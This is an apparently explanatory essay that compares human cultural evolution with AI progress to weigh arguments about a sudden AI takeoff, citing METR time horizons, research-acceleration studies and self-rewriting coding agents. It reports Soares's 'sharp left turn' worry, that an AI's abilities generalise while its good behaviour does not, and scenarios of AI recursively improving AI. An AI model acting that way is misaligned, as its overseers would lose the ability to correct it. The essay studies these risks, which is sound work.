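Geneticists can test some single-mutation explanations by comparing living people with Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct group related to Neanderthals. If a mutation made cumulative culture possible after our lineage separated from theirs, living people should have it and the other two groups should not. The FOXP2 variant once linked to Klein's hypothesis failed this test. Nearly everyone alive today carries some variants missing from the known Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes, but nobody has shown that any of them made cumulative culture possible.

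These comparisons can't rule out an older mutation. If one mutation caused the rise in tool complexity about 600,000 years ago, it could have spread before the lineages separated, and all three groups would have inherited it. Geneticists would then have to find it among the millions of differences between humans and chimpanzees. Key points out that researchers have almost no direct evidence of how genes and culture interacted in this period because they lack Stone Age DNA.

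Brain growth, at least, didn't need an exceptional mutation. Du and colleagues calculated how fast natural selection could enlarge the brain by acting on the ordinary inherited differences between individuals. Over *t* generations, brain size multiplies by

(1 + *eβ*)ᵗ

Here *e* measures how readily brain size can evolve, and *β* is the strength of selection. If *e* is 0.00006 and *β* is 0.28, a typical value for living populations, brains grow by a factor of 1.2 in 11,110 generations, or about 300,000 years. Brains grew more slowly than this within hominin lineages in every interval except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Du and colleagues infer that selection worked in short episodes, too brief to see in the fossils, although weaker, steady selection would also fit.

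All of these tests could have missed a mutation that affected only the brain's wiring. But it would have arisen in hominins who already made tools, and its effect on cumulative culture would have depended on what they could already learn from one another.

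## How is the human case used to predict sudden jumps in AI?

Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans have built cities and spacecraft. Some AI researchers infer from this that a modest improvement to an AI system could make it suddenly and enormously more capable. Hominin history supports only part of this inference. Modest changes in ability did eventually have vast consequences, but most of these came hundreds of thousands of years later, as people added to what earlier generations knew.

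These forecasts concern AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff will probably be slow, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He gives a fast takeoff a probability of about a third. Even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards, since world output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

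### The argument for a jump

The argument has four premises:

1. A human brain is only about three to four times the size of a chimpanzee brain and has much the same parts.
2. Human achievements are vastly greater than those of chimpanzees.
3. A modest change in a mind can therefore bring a very large gain in what it can do.
4. AI may pass through a change of this kind quickly.

If all four claims hold, AI systems could go from limited to overwhelming ability with little warning. Evidence from hominin history can test every part of this argument except how quickly AI will change.

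The best-known defender of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, compares the human case to a nuclear chain reaction. A reaction runs away when a little more of the same activity takes it past the point where it sustains itself, without the neutrons hitting any harder. Humans likewise have no brain part for engineering that chimpanzees lack, so the supplement treats the gap between the two species as evidence of at least one threshold in intelligence.

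Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), where he contrasted a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 with one of 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the lower factor leaves about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while the higher one multiplies their number by about 22,000. The same mathematics applies to a skill that each person passes on, on average, to slightly fewer or slightly more than one other person.

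But a threshold alone doesn't make the change fast. A round of fission in a nuclear weapon takes a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a round of cultural transmission can take a generation. At 25 years each, 10,000 generations last 250,000 years. Hominins could have crossed a real threshold without anyone alive at the time noticing.

### What Yudkowsky infers from brain evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, rather than to brain size. He argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement of an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to produce a human, humans would have evolved much sooner.

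The popular version of the argument is weaker if the important changes were in the algorithms, because the ratio of brain sizes then can't show that the whole change was modest. Alexander also gives Yudkowsky's comparison of neuron counts, which roughly quadruple from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. Only the second increase went with world-changing abilities, which could mean that humans crossed a threshold of size or that something other than size made the difference.

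In 2021 Yudkowsky argued instead from the number of useful genetic changes that separate humans from their ape-like ancestors, which can't be very large because natural selection adds them slowly. Yet the resulting brain, which evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, is general enough to design nuclear plants. He concludes that a small change to a mind can extend its abilities to many new subjects at once.

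Nobody knows how many of the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees affect learning, or how much each contributes, so we can't yet use genetics to determine how small the change was.

Yudkowsky separately argues that improvements to the brain kept bringing benefits. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let a slightly smaller brain do the same work, and extra thinking was of little use, natural selection would have favoured the smaller brain because it used less energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total.

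He also argues that improvements can't have become much less beneficial over time. A new mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a small fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to a whole population of *N* individuals. If it does spread, it takes about

2 ln(*N*)/*s*

generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations, or 22,000 years. With an advantage of only 0.1%, its chance falls to 0.2% and it needs about 26,000 generations, or 650,000 years. If later improvements had been that weak, few could have spread in the time available.

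The fossils support Yudkowsky to the extent that brain growth didn't taper off. Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew faster in later species. But a reproductive advantage is not the same as a gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky makes an exception for sexual selection, which can disproportionately reward a slight edge in intelligence. Culture is probably a more important exception. A slightly better learner benefits more when there is more to learn, so a growing stock of knowledge could have kept selection strong even if each improvement added less ability than the last.

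The existence of only one technological species is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. He argues that if gains in intelligence had become steadily harder to achieve, close competitors should have had time to catch up. Our species did have close competitors until about 40,000 years ago. Neanderthal tool-making involved as many steps as much of the *Homo sapiens* tool-making of the time. Both species inherited a great deal from the same ancestors, so the hominin lineage still pulled far ahead of other apes. But humans have no close rival today because the others recently went extinct, and comparing humans with living chimpanzees leaves out every species in between.

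### Soares and the "sharp left turn"

In 2022 Soares made an influential version of the argument. He expects that at some point an AI system will begin to work well in subjects far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, much as humans became able to do things they had not evolved to do. He calls this the "sharp left turn". Such a turn doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

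Soares's main worry is that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations, but its good behaviour would not. Evolution gave humans desires that used to lead to more offspring. People later understood reproduction well enough to invent contraception, and they often use it to satisfy those desires without having children.

Soares's evidence for the jump in ability is that humans broke sharply with earlier trends in measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight an animal can carry. The breaks are real, but they reflect a change in the stock of knowledge, so these are poor measures of a change in minds. Brains had reached their present size by about 300,000 years ago, but nobody flew until the 1780s.

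Soares lists several replies he often hears, including that humans beat other animals only because they invented culture and that nothing in AI could repeat such an advantage. He chose not to rebut these replies in that piece.

### Did natural selection overlook something simple?

Christiano accepts that the human case looks like a jump, but he thinks it has an explanation that wouldn't apply to AI. In passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he argues that natural selection on chimpanzees did not mainly favour making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three without helping them much at the time. Once selection began to favour these abilities, they could improve very quickly.

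Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years but has no sales department. When it sets one up, sales rise from almost nothing to millions, although the products are no better. Christiano argues that AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along. If a simple change made a system much more useful, they would make that change early, while the system was still weak in other ways, so the gains would arrive in smaller steps.

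Christiano also notes that natural selection does not favor traits for their future benefits, and that individuals may gain very little by passing on what they know, even if doing so greatly benefits the group.

Yudkowsky replied that this explains away the only example we have. He argued that natural selection found a change that opened up many subjects at once, whatever it was favouring, so AI developers might find one too. He also denied that earlier systems must have nearly the same impact as later ones. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the relevant brain machinery but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the environment.

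The two positions are more compatible than they appear in the exchange. The human case can show that a change with very wide effects is possible. Christiano's reply addresses the separate question of whether AI developers would come to such a change late, after building up many other abilities.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply by asking whether simple changes would have made other species much better at accumulating culture. If so, we need to know why no other species made them. Ngo considered three explanations and gave each a rough probability of being the most important:

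- Culture becomes useful abruptly once other abilities make copying reliable (40%).
- Culture would have been useful, but natural selection had trouble favouring it because its benefits depend on other individuals (45%). A speaker needs a listener, for instance, and the listener needs a reason to trust the speaker.
- Cultural skills are complicated and require other advanced abilities first (15%).

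Only the difficulty of selecting for a shared benefit clearly supports Christiano's view. It also fits the rarity barrier in Boyd and Richerson's model, where learning from others helps an individual only once others know something worth learning. A developer who tests a finished AI system against a library of human knowledge does not face that barrier.

The abrupt-usefulness explanation supports Yudkowsky, because AI could also become useful abruptly. In Ngo's example, raising copying accuracy from 90% to 95% doubles the average number of times a skill is passed on before someone fails to copy it, from 10 to 20. But skills differ in difficulty, so the number of skills that survive may still rise smoothly.

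The third explanation gets some support from the fossils, since hominin brains began to grow more than a million years before tool-making became much more complex. That delay would make sense if culture required other abilities first, or if populations were too small or scattered to keep what individuals invented.

Ngo doubted that AI developers would do much better than evolution at noticing simple improvements. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential critique by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. He gave a probability of about 50% that simple changes were available to other species, and about 30% that developers will continually pursue all such changes to AI. He became only slightly more confident in a very fast takeoff, because many other considerations matter.

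### Was the ability missing in apes?

The experiments with apes count against any version of Christiano's reply in which chimpanzees lack the relevant ability altogether. At Chimfunshi, about a fifth of the chimpanzees learned from a trained companion how to do a task that none of them had solved alone. Young chimpanzees in Uganda also watch others most closely when the food is rare or hard to process. If watching helps them eat better, natural selection has probably favoured some forms of social learning in apes all along.

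Chimpanzees do not seem to improve repeatedly on their cultural practices. Christiano could therefore still be right that selection never did much to favour accumulation itself, but nobody has measured how strongly selection acted on the ability to accumulate culture in apes or early hominins.

In a thought experiment Ngo suggested, someone breeds monkeys for many generations, each time choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect steadier progress than hominins made, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump. The experiment would come closer to an answer, but it would take far too long to carry out, and no natural population provides a substitute.

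### Better minds or more knowledge?

In a 2008 debate, later published as a book, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about what made humans so powerful. Hanson put more weight on the spread of culture, which lets a useful discovery reach many people, than on the abilities of individual minds. He expected advances in AI to spread through the economy in a similar way, instead of giving one system a decisive lead.

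Hanson did expect a different kind of sudden change. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes in 2013, Hanson counts four past transitions to faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. From these he predicts a fifth, after which the economy would double in a week to a month. However, the date for humans doesn't fit the stone tools well, because their complexity grew slowly until about 600,000 years ago, and even then the growth rate may have risen gradually.

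Research on cultural evolution offers some support for Hanson's emphasis. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over generations rather than from innate brainpower. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, applies this to forecasting, arguing that gaining symbolic language and cumulative technology was a "zero-to-one difference" that can happen only once.

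Yudkowsky considered this objection in 2013. He accepted that a jump from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating some might bring most of the benefit, and that AI couldn't repeat it. But he doubted that humans are near the limit. People have to explain their ideas in words and train every newcomer for years, while AI systems might copy a whole skill directly. He also pointed to the printing press, which came long after speech and writing but still seems to have brought enormous gains.

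The printing press supports his claim that better communication could still bring benefits after speech. It also brought a large gain without any change in the brain, which weakens the case for treating the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a measure of how much their minds differ.

To separate the effects of inherited capacity from those of the stock of knowledge, we can look for cases where one stayed the same while the other changed. People 20,000 years ago had essentially the same inherited capacity as people today, but no metal, writing or farming. Everything added since then, including the nuclear plants and spacecraft that make the contrast with chimpanzees so striking, belongs to the stock of knowledge.

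Apes raised around people provide a rough test of how far some access to human knowledge can take an animal without a human brain. Kanzi the bonobo learned to communicate with symbols and to make stone flakes, which goes well beyond anything known from wild bonobos. But no ape raised this way has come close to mastering what an ordinary child learns. Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining a device that transfers skills directly between chimpanzees. He thinks they would still never understand linear algebra.

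Children working alone on Dean and colleagues' puzzle box also did much better than chimpanzees, which suggests a gap in individual ability. But even three-year-olds have already learned a lot from others, so the test can't separate inherited ability from learning.

Human achievements therefore needed both a different brain and a large stock of knowledge, and their contributions can't be separated into fixed shares. The evidence supports the premise that a change in minds made a very large gain possible, but it counts against the stronger claim that such a change produces the gain by itself.

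### How long did the gap take to open?

Alexander tried to map human evolution onto the timescale of AI. He matched 500 million years of animal evolution to the history of AI research, which he started in 1955. On that scale, the 7 million years between the common ancestor with chimpanzees and modern humans correspond to about one year of AI history. He called the comparison very unlikely and forced, and the result depends almost entirely on the starting points. If animal evolution is replaced with all of life's history, roughly 4 billion years, the same 7 million years correspond to about six weeks. If the 500 million years are kept but the transition is counted only from when brains reached their present size, it takes about two weeks.

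The archaeological record is more informative about how the gap between humans and chimpanzees opened. Until about 600,000 years ago, hominins' stone tools took hardly more steps to make than the most complicated chimpanzee tool, although *Homo erectus* already had a brain roughly twice the size of a chimpanzee's. By this measure, hominins advanced very little during more than a million years with larger brains. But stone tools leave out a good deal. *Homo erectus* also spread from Africa to Java, and some hominins brought fire into caves.

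In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that AI will overtake human researchers when it improves things about as fast as they do, because a slower AI must come before a faster one. He compared this to culture, which should have overtaken biological evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominin history they had ever been equally fast.

Tools and fossils allow a rough comparison of how fast technology and brains changed. Hominin brains have roughly tripled in size in about 3.2 million years, an average doubling time of about 1.9 million years. The number of steps in the longest tool-making sequences doubled about every 1.5 million years between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, and about every 440,000 years since. Technology therefore seems to have changed at about the same pace as brains for over a million years before it began changing faster. The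 match could be a coincidence, because steps in a sequence and brain volume are very different measures. But these figures don't suggest that culture began changing much faster than biology as soon as hominins depended on it.

That is also a problem for a calculation by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks the human jump has no bearing on AI. In Pope's account, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans found a new way to pass some of this learning to the next generation, and progress accelerated because learning could then accumulate across lifetimes. AI training already draws on what people and earlier systems have produced, so on this view it has no similar bottleneck left to remove. Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible for other reasons, such as AI systems speeding up AI research.

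Pope estimates the size of the human jump by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. He calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reached the next generation. Yet handaxe makers, who very probably learned from one another, added a lasting new behaviour only about once every 175,000 years.

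One possible reason is that early hominins passed on much less than Pope assumes. Another is that most of what they passed on was not new. A child who learns to make the same handaxe as her mother has learned a great deal, but the group's stock of knowledge hasn't grown. Pope's figure counts this replacement as progress. His explanation of the jump could still be correct if generations slowly came to pass on more knowledge, until groups gained it faster than they lost it, but archaeologists can't measure how much was passed on at any given date.

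## Does the comparison hold for AI systems trained on human knowledge?

The comparison holds on one point, that a smooth gain in ability could cross a threshold after which progress feeds on itself. But hominin history is a poor guide to when or how fast this would happen in AI, because AI systems start with knowledge that people took millions of years to accumulate, and developers can copy those systems exactly. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show rapid and in some cases accelerating progress, but they don't establish whether AI has crossed such a threshold.

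### Capacity, stock and rate in AI

For AI, capacity is what a model can learn from data and improve on. It depends on the model's design, training method and computing power. The stock is the human writing, code and data that the model trains on, plus whatever AI systems add, such as proofs, programs and better training methods. The rate is how fast those additions lead to further ones.

The capacity for cumulative culture is harder to separate from the stock of accumulated knowledge in AI than in people. A newborn child has the capacity but none of the knowledge, whereas training gives a model much of both, and test scores reflect both. A model may therefore outscore its predecessor because it is better at learning or because it was trained on better data.

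Accumulated knowledge can also raise capacity much faster in AI systems than it could in hominins. A useful mutation can take tens of thousands of years to spread through a population, but AI developers can build a better training method into their next model within months.

### Where AI and hominins differ

AI models train on a large part of what people have written, so they skip both the rarity barrier in Boyd and Richerson's model and Vinding's one-off step from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating some. But a large stock of knowledge makes small gains in ability more valuable. A model that gets slightly better at using what it has read may improve in medicine, law and chemistry at the same time.

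A trained model can be copied exactly and lasts as long as someone stores the file. AI is therefore already far past the threshold at which skills survive, so better copying can't produce another jump by crossing it.

An improved AI model can reach millions of users on the day of its release, while a new hominin technique had to spread through visits and migration, so any take-off would be faster in calendar time. The drawback is that many copies of one model may all try the same things, as people tended to do in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups.

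Developers also select AI for usefulness from the start, which Christiano expects to make progress smoother. Limited computing power also tends to smooth progress, because testing even a good idea requires it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described computing power as a constraint that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### When would AI progress feed on itself?

In the accumulation equation, culture takes off when existing traits give rise to new ones faster than the population loses old ones. AI systems need not lose much knowledge. Their main obstacle is that discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone. The closest counterpart of the cultural threshold is therefore the point at which AI's own discoveries speed up research by more than the difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes one version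 of this, a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving AI software on a fixed amount of hardware.

A small calculation shows how the threshold works. Suppose AI software improves until it does the same work with half the computing power, and call this one doubling of efficiency. Each doubling multiplies the research effort available by *e*, because the same hardware now supports more AI research. It also multiplies the effort needed for the next doubling by *h*. With hardware and staff fixed, each doubling takes

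*h*/*e*

times as long as the one before. If *h* is 1.5 and *e* is 1.4, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so progress slows. If *e* is 1.6, each takes 6% less time, and after ten doublings the next one takes about half as long as the first.

Smooth growth in ability could carry *e* past *h*, because people limit the pace less as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) take over more of the work. If agents did half of a laboratory's research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times. A rise from 90% to 95% therefore speeds up research far more than a rise from 50% to 55%, even though agents take over the same amount of additional work.

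People might not notice when the threshold was crossed. At first, each doubling would come only slightly sooner than the last, and developers who were also adding hardware and staff would see faster progress anyway.

### Longer tasks

The evaluation group METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, experts first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, to establish how long each takes a person. METR then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

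*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

Forecasters underestimated that speed-up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The model Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. However, the model's true horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

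Runaway feedback would tend to produce a hyperbolic curve, which grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date. METR found that a steady exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one for models released up to March 2025. A later rise in the growth rate could be the start of a hyperbolic curve or a change from one steady rate to another, and a year or two of data isn't enough to tell which.

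In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research had also become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some abilities still followed an exponential trend, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

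The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Smooth gains that look sudden

AI researchers have disagreed about whether language models gain abilities gradually or suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did little better than chance and much larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. When they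 gave partial credit for arithmetic answers instead of marking each one right or wrong, scores improved smoothly with model size.

Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that is right 50% of the time on each step solves 0.1% of such problems. At 70% it solves 3%, and at 90% it solves 35%. Accuracy on each step rises by equal amounts, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

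A jump in pass-or-fail scores can still matter in practice. A program that needs ten correct steps is useless with nine, so an AI system that improves smoothly can become useful quite suddenly. The scores are misleading only when taken as evidence that the underlying ability jumped.

METR's time horizons have a related problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model improving at a constant pace would appear to leap ahead between 2 and 30 minutes.

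The choice of measure makes an even bigger difference in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. They tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. They compared the models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts.

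Researchers measured how efficiently a model used computing time to reach a given result. Efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. But when the researchers ignored computing time and compared only the final results, scores had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break.

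Part of the explanation may be that experts improve more and more slowly as they work. Suppose an expert reaches half of their final score after 5 hours, 90% after 20 and all of it after 40. A model that reaches half the expert's score in 40 hours is an eighth as efficient as the expert. A model that reaches 90% in that time is half as efficient, and one that matches the expert is equally efficient, so gaining the last tenth of the score doubles efficiency. Models whose scores rise steadily could therefore seem to speed up suddenly as they approach the expert's level. The gain in efficiency would still be real, and it would matter for feedback because research uses a lot of computing power.

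Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn report that efficiency doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the index before the break in December 2025, and with every 4.6-point rise since. Combined with the doubling times, these figures imply that the index rose by about 13 points a year before the break and 18 afterwards. General ability therefore grew roughly a third faster after the break, while efficiency grew nearly five times as fast. A smooth change in one measure can accompany an abrupt change in another, although index points have no natural size, so equal gains in points may not be equal improvements in ability.

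### How much research can AI do?

OpenAI has tracked how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

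The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% may not reflect ability alone. Researchers probably learned which tasks suit agents, which would raise the rate, but they may also have given agents harder work as they improved, which would lower it.

OpenAI's September figures also show that agents still depended on people. By mid-August, agents did 3.1 workdays of activity for each day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did little high-level planning. OpenAI warned that overall research would probably speed up less than these measures suggest, because the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

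AI models also have much shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with estimates for the same models based on METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or even impossible. This gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as forecasts of performance on real work, though a short horizon can still grow quickly.

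The most direct study of feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. To determine whether *e* exceeds *h*, we would need to know whether the speed-up is growing faster than the problems are getting harder. Even a reliable estimate of a twofold speed-up wouldn't show this.

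Archaeologists would recognise the question of whether Anthropic's models improved through a sudden jump or a faster steady rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of the models' scores on a capabilities index. METR had argued that a single jump could not fully explain the scores, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. With only a few models, a jump, a steeper slope and a combination of the two are hard to tell apart.

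### Do models invent, or recombine?

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Some only adjusted a known method, others combined known methods, and a few changed a component of a known method. None contained a component that was new to the literature. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI likewise found that models working on Epoch's own research tasks reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

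This is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems, because the human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study didn't invent a component either. They combined known methods in 72% of their submissions, adjusted one in 20% and modified a component in the other 8%. In Lewis and Laland's simulations of culture, invention from scratch had no significant effect, while combining and modifying traits could produce exponential growth. AI research might therefore speed up for some time through recombination alone. In Derex's terms, though, refinement eventually reaches a limit unless someone adds a new effect.

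Selecting good ideas may be a more immediate problem. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement between researchers. AI systems that produce many ideas but can't tell which ones work could have the same problem as the societies in Winters and Charbonneau's model that adopted too many random changes.

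Clear feedback makes selection easier. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or slightly more, though the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. Both models were affected to a similar degree. This suggests that models start from a lower level on problems without a clear score, but it gives no reason to think that progress on those problems is slower.

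### Do AI agents build on one another's work?

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an experiment in accumulating improvements over generations of AI agents. It starts with one coding agent, which rewrites parts of its own program. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps the working ones in an archive, from which it picks parents for the next round. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in one test, up from 20%. Results were worse in a version that built only on the latest agent and in one where the agent making the changes never improved.

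The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so the improvement came from better tools and working methods. People's stock of tools and methods has also grown over the past 20,000 years while their capacity stayed constant. But the researchers supplied the test for what counted as better, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can choose their own direction. A run of 80 rounds is also too short to show whether the gains would continue.

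Models can also distort knowledge when they pass it on in their own words. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025), Jérémy Perez and colleagues, including Derex, had language models pass texts along a chain. Properties such as length and positivity drifted towards values typical of the model, and they drifted more when the instructions left more freedom. A computer can copy a file perfectly, but a model that summarises another model's findings may lose what was unusual about them.

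Individual models have become better at building on their own results. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the thirtieth hour of computing time, compared with 43% for the newer Fable 5.1. Older models often found one workable solution and then only adjusted its settings, somewhat like the chimpanzees that kept using an adequate technique.

### Which forecasts can use hominin history?

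Hominin history supports treating an AI take-off as possible even without a sudden improvement in any one model. It also gives a reason to expect a delay between a gain in ability and its largest effects, since people had modern-sized brains for about 300,000 years before they built spacecraft. A test of a single new model may therefore underestimate what many copies could achieve once they have built up shared knowledge. But AI systems could accumulate knowledge much faster than hominins did, so the length of the human delay can't be used to predict theirs.

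Forecasts of when and how fast AI will advance need data from AI itself, and they are sensitive to how researchers measure its progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their new doubling time for efficiency into the existing AI Futures Model, its probability that better choice of experiments alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, and that large AI projects will improve as fast as small experiments on one chip.

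AI companies' own records would provide better evidence about the threshold. If each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the last while hardware and staff stayed the same, AI would probably have passed the threshold. If the doublings sped up only because companies were buying more chips, it might not have.
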